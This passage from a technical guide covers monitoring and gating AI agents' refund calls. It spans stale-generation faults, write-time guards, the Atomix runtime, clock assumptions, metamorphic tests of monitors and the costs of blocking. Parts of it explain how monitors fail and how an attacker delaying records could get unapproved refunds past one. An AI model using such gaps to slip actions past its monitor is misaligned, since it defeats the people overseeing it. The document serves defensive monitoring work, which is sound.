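|---|---|---|---|
| Run one after another | 2.4 s | two refunds after 1.6 s | two refunds after 2.4 s |
| Decide one after another, run in parallel | 0.8 s | two refunds after 0.8 s | one refund after 0.8 s |
| Reserve and release | 0.8 s | two refunds after 0.8 s | two refunds after 1.6 s |

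The gate should keep each reserved place until ten seconds after the refund has returned. R3 limits when refunds take effect, but the gate can observe only dispatch and return. Freeing the place ten seconds after dispatch would be too early. A refund dispatched at 0 s might take effect at 0.7 s. The gate would permit two more at 10.1 s, and if these took effect at 10.2 and 10.3 s, there would be three refunds within 9.6 seconds. If the gate waits until ten seconds after the return, any refund dispatched after the place is freed must take effect more than ten seconds after the first one did.

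If a refund times out, its outcome is unknown, so the gate has to keep the refund's reservation until the payment service reports what happened. After a crash, the gate must also recover its list of reservations before it permits any new calls.

The count has to cover every agent that can issue refunds. If two payments agents have separate gates that each allow two refunds in ten seconds, the shop could pay four in that time. The gates can share one counter, which requires a message exchange for every refund. Alternatively, the shop can permanently allot one of the two refunds to each gate, which requires no messages but prevents a busy agent from using an idle agent's allotment.

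### Information that changes while the model is working

A correct decision can also become wrong before the call takes effect. For order 18, the proof that the approval was less than 60 seconds old relied on the host's own clock reading when the refund returned. The gate had to decide earlier, when the refund was dispatched, 59.890 seconds after the approval's dispatch. If a refund can take up to 800 ms, the approval could have been as old as 60.69 seconds when the money moved. To guarantee R2, the gate may permit a refund only up to 59.2 seconds after the approval's dispatch, so it could not have permitted this one.

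The gap is longer if it includes the time the model needs to write its request. Khan, whose flight-booking example turns on such a gap, calls this fault stale generation: one agent reads a value, another agent changes it during the first agent's generation, and the first agent then acts on the old value. Besides stale generation and the tool-effect reordering found in ToolNode, the study defines two faults:

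- A phantom tool is one that an agent chose while it was available, but that somebody removed or changed before the call.
- A causal cascade occurs when an action remains in force although the system has undone an earlier action whose result it used.

Khan wrote detectors for all four faults and proved them correct with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. For causal cascades, the detector for ordinary logs tests a broader condition, so it can raise false alarms but does not miss a cascade in which an action based on undone data survives.

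To compare ways of preventing stale generation, Khan ran 100 sessions with GPT-4o for each combination of task and method. Locking drops an operation if another one already holds the data it needs. Snapshot isolation lets operations proceed and rejects a write at the end if another agent has changed what the operation read. The table gives the share of sessions with stale generation:

| Method | Edit and review | Plan and execute | Triage |
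|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Khan designed the tasks to cover this range. In the editing task, both agents had to read the same document before either wrote to it, so the 100% does not indicate how common the fault is elsewhere. The remaining 3% were sessions in which an agent read an outdated ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing to the shared store. This version of snapshot isolation checks only operations that write, so it never checked the outdated read. A gate that checks writes but ignores messages between agents has the same weakness.

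On the triage task, prevention by locking raised the cost of a session by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snapshot isolation made no detectable difference when Khan compared separate sessions, but a more sensitive paired comparison found that it used about 8% more tokens on one task. In a test with heavy competition for the same data, the overhead grew in proportion to the share of rejected operations, with roughly one extra generation per rejection.

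How often the fault occurs depends on how agents share data. Khan found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from a public collection, but few of those runs had agents reading and writing the same data. In a separate test with templates based on public examples, five designs without shared data had no cases in 500 sessions, while a design with a shared workspace had 90 cases in 100 sessions. Khan also reproduced a lost update, in which one write silently replaced another, in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow.

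Blocking every action based on a stale reading would stop many harmless ones. Khan gave agents the outdated and the current value in turn and compared their decisions. The reviewer agent decided differently in all 43 cases, the engineer agent in 18 of 33, and the editor agent, whose text didn't depend on the old value, in none of 100. Another language model judged whether the free-text answers differed, and a person who also judged 60 of them agreed with it on 59.

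### Checking at the moment of the write

The service that carries out an action can check the rule in the same step as the write, so that nothing can change between the two. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, asked what such a check should compare. Their test system, ShiftGuard, covers 16 operations on computing infrastructure, such as restarting a job or granting a role. Just before the write in each operation, it introduces a change that either makes the operation unsafe or leaves it safe.

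In one case, an agent wants to promote a data snapshot whose record was at version 17 when the agent read it. An epoch guard blocks the promotion if anything in the system has changed since then. A version guard blocks it if the record has a new version. A predicate guard ignores versions and tests the actual conditions, such as whether the snapshot has passed validation:

| Change before the write | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
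|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Audit field changes, version becomes 18 | blocks | blocks | allows |
| Note in another table, version stays 17 | blocks | allows | allows |

Zheng and colleagues ran all 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, with 3,520 scripted decisions for each guard. They timed each change to fall exactly between the check and the write, if there was a gap:

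| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safely completed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Epoch guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |

A separate check was no better than none when the change happened between the check and the operation. The predicate guard blocked only operations that the change had made unsafe.

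The team chose what share of the changes in these tests would be harmless, so the completion rates don't predict those of a real system. In another test, where the changes came at random times, checking separately from the write led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. Each check ran a fraction of a millisecond before the write, whereas a gate that checks before an 800 ms call leaves a much longer gap.

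A version guard's safety also depends on where the version number comes from. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the model had written into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had received in 43.7% of its requests. If that number matched the changed record's version, the guard let the write through. There were no unsafe writes when the guard used the number that the host had recorded when it served the data.

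The predicate guard can miss hazards because it checks only the conditions somebody has written down. The team tested the guard on five further hazards that its conditions did not cover, and it let all five through in every trial. They included an expired approval and an exhausted quota, which correspond to R2 and R3.

The version guard blocked the expired approval, but only because the test marked the expiry by changing a field in the record. Under R2, an approval becomes too old without anybody changing anything, so a version guard would not notice. The payment service would have to test the age itself, for example with this database command:

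```
UPDATE orders SET refunded = true
WHERE id = 18 AND refunded = false AND revoked = false
  AND approved_at >= clock_timestamp() - interval '59.8 seconds'
```

The command uses the 59.8-second limit from the strict formula for R2, so it would reject the refund for order 18. It protects R2 only if this update itself moves the money. If the service then sends a request to a bank, there is a gap again.

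Neither the version guard nor the epoch guard caught the exhausted quota, because the quota was in another table. Zheng and colleagues studied how to fix a similar hazard, in which an agent deletes a file while somebody else adds a reference to it. A predicate that also searched the table of references worked if the reference was already complete. When the two operations overlapped, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials, because the search used a view of the data from before the reference appeared. Requiring both operations to lock the same row first eliminated the error and raised the median time from 2.11 to 2.31 ms.

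For R3, each refund call would lock the row that holds the refund count, check the count, reserve a place, and then release the lock. Zheng and colleagues cite MasuGate, a system that uses database transactions in this way for shared budgets and stock. The lock is needed only for the reservation, so the slow payment calls can still run in parallel.

The shop keeps approvals and refunds in different services. In a test of the same arrangement, where the system checked authorisation elsewhere and then wrote the change, 9.1% of writes were unsafe when revocations fell between the two steps. Zheng and colleagues suggest tying the authorisation decision to the change with a token that the writing service validates. An approval number in the refund request could serve as this token, but to detect revocations, the payment service would also have to check that the number was still valid and prevent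 a revocation until the refund had finished.

The notice that the gate returns after blocking a call affects whether the model tries the same operation again. Using four small models, the team replayed 1,839 cases in which the gate had blocked an operation that had become unsafe. The models requested the same unsafe operation again in 48.2% of cases when the notice contained only a version-change message and an outdated copy of the data, compared with 1.6% when it contained the failed condition and the current value.

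### Holding effects until earlier work has finished

A write check works only if the service offers one, and many services that send emails or move money do not. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime of the same name that puts a software layer between the agent and its tools. The runtime groups related calls into a transaction and delays their final effects until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive.

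Each transaction gets a number, called an epoch, that increases over time. While the transaction is open, software adapters around the tools record every resource that it reads or may change. The host then seals the transaction, after which Atomix accepts no further reads or effects for it. For every resource, Atomix also keeps a frontier. A frontier of 8 for order 19 means that every transaction with a number below 8 that involves order 19 has finished. A transaction T may commit, which makes its effects final, if:

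```
frontier(r) ≥ epoch(T)   for every resource r that T read or may change
```

Transaction 8 therefore waits for transactions 5 and 7 if they involve the same order, but not for transaction 6 if it involves a different order. If an earlier transaction changes something that transaction 8 has read, transaction 8 aborts and has to start again.

Before the commit, Atomix handles each effect according to its type. It carries out reversible effects, such as a hotel reservation, immediately and cancels them if the transaction aborts. It holds back changes that it can store locally, as well as irreversible effects, such as an email. For an irreversible effect, it returns a message to the agent that the call is queued, so the agent continues without the tool's real result. This matters if the agent's next step depends on that result.

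Mohammadi and colleagues tested four agents that tried to cancel and modify the same orders. Without protection, the agents committed 4.97 rule violations per run. Locking each call separately still left 4.91, because another agent could act between one agent's read and its write. Locking the whole workflow prevented every violation but made agents wait 112 ms on average. Atomix had no violations in 100 runs and no measurable waiting time. Checking for changes at the end and rejecting outdated writes also prevented every violation, but led to about three rejected writes per run with a live model.

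In another test, transactions tried to send 500 emails and then failed or lost their justification. Atomix sent none of these emails, and it delivered all 500 valid emails in a control test. A method that only compensates for effects after they happen sent 400 of the invalid emails. Try-Confirm-Cancel also sent none, but it needed about 50 lines of code for the tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

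Atomix's advantage in recovering from faults is less clear. When the team made calls fail at a 30% rate on retail tasks from τ-bench, agents with Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Most alternatives completed 0% to 7%, but one that restored the workflow from saved checkpoints completed 16 of 30. That method sent 200 of the 500 invalid emails in the other test, so its weakness is in preventing irreversible effects.

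Atomix does not check rules such as R3 itself, but a developer can add a test that runs just before each commit. If every refund is a transaction that lists the shop's refund limit as a resource, the refunds have to commit one after another, and the test for order 21 can count the two refunds before it. But Atomix releases a refund only when its transaction commits, so the payment calls would also run one after another. Treating all three refunds as one transaction would let the test count them together, but if the test failed, none of them would run.

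These guarantees depend on the adapters and the host. In tests with adapters that named too few resources, 66 of 200 trials violated a rule. When the developers gave the email tool the wrong effect type, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. The prototype runs in a single process and does not yet coordinate agents on several hosts. The host must also advance each frontier correctly. If an agent hangs, later transactions on the same order wait until the host stops waiting for it. If the host advances the frontier too soon, Atomix may release a refund before an earlier revocation arrives, just as a false watermark can lead a monitor to a wrong verdict.

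## Testing a monitor and acting on inconclusive verdicts

A false watermark, a clock bound that is too small or an adapter that lists too few resources can make a correct algorithm give a wrong verdict. Before anyone relies on a monitor, its developer should write down the assumptions about time and records that it depends on, then test it with traces that reach the limits of those assumptions. A monitor that passes will still return "inconclusive" for some refunds, so the shop also has to decide how to handle those refunds.

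### Stating the assumptions

Host-based intrusion detection searches the records of what programs do on a computer for signs of an attack. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed how this field reasons about time. They argue that a timestamp supports no conclusion until somebody has stated a time model, which has five components:

1. The time domain: the unit of time and the treatment of equal timestamps.
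2. The meaning of each source's timestamps and the largest error of its clock.
3. Delivery: how late a record can arrive.
4. The basis of order: timestamps within one source, timestamps across sources, or recorded causal links.
5. The verdict policy: when a result becomes final.

They also separate four levels of guarantee, because "formally correct" can refer to any of them:

| Level | Question | Example |
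|---|---|---|
| Specification | Is it clear what counts as a violation? | R1 written as a formula |
| Evaluation | Does the algorithm apply that definition correctly? | VeriMon, with its machine-checked proof |
| Certificate | Can somebody check a single verdict independently? | WhyMon, which gives a proof for each verdict that a separate verified program checks |
| Correspondence | Do the records describe what happened? | Every clock stays within 100 ms of true time |

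A guarantee at one level does not carry over to the next. For example, VeriMon's proof does not prevent wrong verdicts caused by an approval service whose clock is two seconds fast.

Heinzl and Nissl then audited which assumptions published systems state. They selected 175 papers and checked the full text of 160 by searching for keywords and reading the passages they found. They found no system with a stated numeric bound on the clock difference that remains after synchronisation. Of 52 papers on detectors that read a computer's event records, four described how the input was ordered, and none specified when the detector's conclusions would still hold despite late or missing records. Of these 52 papers, 38 were on newer detectors, most of which trace how processes and files affect each other. In 28 of the 38, the researchers trusted the evidence or put tampering out of scope. The audit did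 not cover the time domain or the verdict policy.

All this evidence comes from intrusion detection, so it does not show how often developers of agent monitors leave the same assumptions unstated. The components apply to any monitor that reads timestamps, however. For the refund monitor, a statement could be as short as this:

| Component | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Time domain | Timestamps are in milliseconds. If two services record the same time, the order is unknown. |
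| Meaning and clocks | Each service stamps the moment when an approval or refund takes effect. The error, including rounding, is at most 100 ms either way. |
| Delivery | Records arrive within 90 seconds. Each service numbers its records and sends its latest number every second. |
| Order | Sequence numbers order events within a service, and recorded messages order events across services. Timestamps do so only if they differ by more than 200 ms. |
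| Verdict policy | "Satisfied" and "violated" are final. If a verdict is still inconclusive after 90 seconds, a member of staff takes over. |

The survey's checklist adds questions about identity and attackers. Here, the order number and call identifier connect a refund to its approval. An attacker may write text that the agents read, but cannot change, delay or delete the services' records.

A developer should measure the clocks before signing such a statement. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study by Buchholz and Tjaden, who found that only about 74% of some 8,000 web servers had clocks within 10 seconds of a reference clock.

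### Altering recorded traces

Nobody knows the correct verdict for most recorded runs, but a developer can still test the monitor by altering a trace in a way that has a known effect on what the monitor may conclude. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, which *AgentAssay* (2026) describes as checking properties that must hold across related inputs.

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define four alterations: swapping two neighbouring events, losing one, repeating one and replacing one with another. Their traces contain no timestamps, so a developer also has to add delays and clock shifts. The procedure for the refund monitor starts with a recorded trace and its verdict:

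1. Swap the positions of two neighbouring concurrent events in the input, leaving their timestamps alone. The verdict must not change, because the position in the file is not evidence.
2. Treat the recorded timestamps as the true times, and shift each service's timestamps by up to 100 ms. The monitor may return the true verdict or "inconclusive", but never the opposite of the true verdict. This test needs a trace in which no message appears to arrive before somebody sent it.
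3. Deliver a record late. Until it arrives, the monitor may give only verdicts that the record cannot overturn. Afterwards, it must reach the original verdict.
4. Deliver a record more than once. The verdict must not change.
5. Remove a record. The monitor may keep its verdict if the remaining records are enough to prove it, and must otherwise return "inconclusive".

The table applies each test to order 17 or 18, using only the two services' records:

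| Test | Change | Rule | Sound result | Result of a typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Order 17's refund comes before its approval in the file | R1 | inconclusive, as before | "satisfied" becomes "violated" |
| Clock shift | Order 17's approval moves to 12:00:00.350 and its refund to 12:00:00.300 | R1 | inconclusive | violated |
| Delay | Order 18's approval record arrives 5 s after its refund record | R1 | inconclusive for 5 s, then satisfied | violated |
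| Duplicate | Order 18's refund record arrives three times | R3 | satisfied | violated |
| Loss | Order 18's approval record never arrives, but the service's later records do | R1 | inconclusive | violated |

The swap test catches monitors that mistake the order of their input for the order of events. *Sound Concurrent Traces for Online Monitoring Technical Report* (2024) explains that many monitors need a single sequence, which forces an arbitrary order on concurrent events, and that a wrong order can lead to a wrong verdict. A monitor that sorts by timestamp passes the swap test but fails the clock shift test, so neither test can replace the other.

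Testing a monitor with single swaps of neighbouring events is not enough. Suppose an approval, a note on the customer's account and a refund are all concurrent and appear in that order. Swapping either neighbouring pair leaves the approval before the refund, and it takes a second swap to reverse them. Kauffman and colleagues prove that testing single faults is enough, but their proof requires immunity on every possible trace. A test suite covers only a few traces, so it should make several swaps in a row.

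Tests should also shift clocks by several different amounts. In *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026) randomly shifted timestamps in an artificial trace where each candidate event lay just outside a rule's time window, so none should have matched. Shifts of up to half the window's length produced false matches for 12.0% of the events they checked. The figure rose to 24.8% for shifts of up to one window length, then fell to 9.8% for shifts of up to five window lengths because the larger shifts scattered the events too widely. For R2, a false match would make an expired approval look valid. The most useful tests therefore place approvals just inside and just outside the 60-second limit and shift them across it.

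The same team showed the effect of leaving clocks unaligned, using network records from 21 receivers whose clocks each started at zero. One rule matched 11.64% of the relevant events when they checked each receiver separately, but 91.59% when they merged the records by timestamp, because events recorded on different continents appeared to belong together.

A developer needs at least three tests for record loss: dropping a record from the middle of a sequence, dropping the last record before a pause, and silencing a whole service. The monitor can detect missing records from sequence numbers and alive messages, but it needs a timeout to detect a silent service.

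Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, ran tests of this kind on monitors for a simulated swarm of four surveillance vehicles, with missions planned by a language model. An ordinary central monitor reported compliance in three of the nine cases where a violation occurred, while the team's own monitor never did. When they removed their monitor's check for missing numbers, it wrongly reported compliance once, after a record was lost. When they removed its timeout instead, it did so in two cases where they had silenced a vehicle.

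They also destroyed the program that collected the vehicles' records, along with everything it had not yet forwarded. If that program had assigned the sequence numbers, the loss went undetected for the rest of the mission, because its replacement began a new sequence. If the vehicles had assigned them, the monitor detected the loss, but only after a delay during which it still reported compliance. These false reports stopped when each verdict applied only up to the latest time for which every vehicle had confirmed its records. To recover the lost records, the vehicles also had to keep copies until the monitor, and not just the collecting program, had confirmed receipt.

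The suite also needs runs whose correct verdict is clear, including deliberate violations such as a workflow without its approval step, to expose a monitor that returns "inconclusive" too often. Checking that agents complete their tasks is a poor substitute. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) planted faults in ten workflows and found that test suites based on task success caught only about half of the permission violations. For short traces, a developer can also list every event order compatible with the trace and check whether an "inconclusive" verdict was necessary.

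Altered traces test the monitor but not the software that produces the records. Jepsen, a project that tests databases under faults, has tools that move the clocks of running machines by up to 262 seconds in either direction. Jumps that large break the shop's 100 ms assumption, and the test checks whether anyone notices. A refund stamped minutes before its dispatch should make the monitor stop using that clock. Jepsen's tests can find errors but cannot prove a system correct, and the same is true of altered traces.

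### Four rates to report

The results of the tests, and later of the monitor in use, fit into four figures:

- The false alarm rate is the share of compliant refunds that the monitor reports as violations.
- The missed violation rate is the share of actual violations that it reports as satisfied.
- The inconclusive rate is the share of all refunds for which it reaches no definite verdict.
- The time to verdict runs from the refund's effect to the first definite verdict. The median hides long waits, so the slowest 1% should appear beside it, along with the number of refunds that never got a verdict.

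The first two rates require knowledge of what really happened, which a developer has in a simulation or can establish for a sample of real cases. Suppose a test of R1 contains 1,000 refunds:

| | Satisfied | Violated | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 compliant refunds | 930 | 2 | 48 |
| 20 violations | 1 | 14 | 5 |

The false alarm rate is 2 in 980, or 0.2%, and the missed violation rate is 1 in 20, or 5%. Both would be zero for a sound monitor whose assumptions hold, so each of the two false alarms and the one missed violation points to a fault in the monitor or a false assumption. The inconclusive rate is 5.3%. The inconclusive verdicts include five violations that the monitor did not catch, but the missed violation rate does not count them as missed.

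Some inconclusive verdicts are unavoidable. Suppose the shop pays refunds through two servers, and a monitor of R3 has records of two refunds from the first server and nothing from the second. Either the second server paid a third refund and an attacker blocked its messages, or it paid nothing and the attacker blocked its messages anyway. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, so if it must give a definite answer by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues prove this for a class of rules that combine events from several sources.

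Their experiments also show why one rate alone can mislead. They varied what each vehicle sent in a period and counted the monitor's verdicts over three runs:

| What each vehicle sent | Bytes per period | False reports of compliance | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events, plus latest number and sign of life | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Only latest number and sign of life | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
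| Only the events | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Somebody who compared the designs only by their inconclusive rate would choose the last one, which is the only unsound one. It saved 24 bytes, but that saving made about a third of its verdicts wrong. The second design never gave a false report, but it never detected a violation either.

### Responses to an inconclusive verdict

The shop's response should depend on why the verdict is inconclusive and whether anybody can undo the call. A refund, for example, may be reversible until the bank has paid it out.

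| Response | Reversible call | Irreversible call |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Seldom worth the disruption | Suitable if a mistake is expensive |
| Allow and flag | Suitable if somebody reviews it in time to undo it | Suitable only if the expected loss is small |
| Wait for late records | Suitable if the agent has other work to do | Suitable if the rule's time limit permits |
| Ask the service for its own order | Useful in a later review | Worth doing before the call |
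| Add synchronisation | Suitable if the same doubt keeps recurring | Usually the best long-term answer |

The shop can block the call only before it runs. If the verdict comes later, the shop can still stop other actions that depend on the refund. A flag is useful only if a person reads it while the call can still be reversed, so the review needs its own deadline.

Waiting helps only when a record is in transit, and it may conflict with the rule. Under the shop's assumptions, an approval's record may take 90 seconds to arrive, and by then R2 no longer accepts the approval.

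Pausing before the call can also prevent doubt about order. If the payment service had stamped order 17's refund after 12:00:00.450 instead of at 12:00:00.400, the two timestamps would have been more than 200 ms apart, enough to settle R1. According to Jepsen's *cockroachdb beta 20160829*, Google's Spanner database waits after every write to secure the order of transactions, whereas CockroachDB, which has less accurate clocks, blocks only when a read is contested and gives a weaker guarantee. A gate could likewise pause only refunds that follow an approval by less than 200 ms.

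A service that handled both events may have recorded in its database which came first. The payment service could report which of the refunds for orders 19 to 21 came third, or whether a refund that timed out went through. It cannot report whether the refund for order 17 came before or after the approval, because the approval is in another service's database.

Synchronisation prevents the doubt from arising. The host can wait for the approval to return before it sends the refund, or the payment service can require the approval number. Every refund then takes a little longer, including those that were never in doubt, so synchronisation is easiest to justify when many verdicts are inconclusive for the same reason.

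### When blocking pays

If the only choices are to block or to allow, the decision depends on their costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $200 and a block costs $5 in staff time and annoyance. Let p be the chance that the refund breaks the rule, given everything the shop knows. Allowing it then costs 200p on average, so blocking is cheaper if:

```
200 × p > 5,   that is, if p > 2.5%
```

This calculation assumes that every block costs $5. If only needless blocks cost money, the condition becomes 200p > 5(1 − p), and the threshold falls slightly, to 2.4%.

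The shop can also query the payment service before deciding whether to allow or block the call. If a query costs $0.50 and always resolves the verdict, the shop pays $0.50 each time and another $5 when it has to block. For p = 1%, the average cost is $0.55, compared with $2 for allowing and $5 for blocking. The query is the cheapest choice for any p between about 0.3% and 90%.

Estimating p is hard. The share of compatible orders that violate the rule is not a reliable estimate, because compatible orders need not be equally likely. For order 17, the refund comes first in one of two compatible orders, so this method would put p at 50% and make blocking an obvious choice. But if the payments agent almost always waits for word of the approval, the refund rarely comes first, even when nobody recorded the message.

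Adding records that provide no information about whether the refund came too early also changes the share. Suppose the approval service writes a note after approving order 17, and the note is concurrent with the refund. The refund then precedes the approval in only one of three compatible orders, so the share falls to a third. If the service had written the note before the approval, the share would be two thirds.

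Clock bounds alone do not give the probability either, because they limit the size of the error without showing how likely each error is. If every error within 100 ms were equally likely, the two clocks' errors were independent and nothing else were known, the chance that order 17's refund came first would be about 3.1%, just above the threshold. If the errors were usually within 20 ms, the chance would be far below the threshold.

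The shop can get a better estimate from past cases by settling a sample of inconclusive verdicts with evidence from the services and counting the violations. In the test of 1,000 refunds, 5 of the 53 inconclusive cases (9.4%) were violations, so blocking would be worthwhile if real refunds resembled the test. Small samples leave much uncertainty. If the shop finds 4 violations in 400 cases, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to just over 2.5%, so the sample does not quite rule out that blocking would be worthwhile.

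Past cases are also a poor guide if someone can cause inconclusive verdicts on purpose. If the shop allows every doubtful refund because violations have been rare, an attacker who learns to delay the approval service's records can get unapproved refunds through. The shop should therefore estimate p separately for each cause of doubt, and block irreversible refunds while a service that should be reporting is sending no records.
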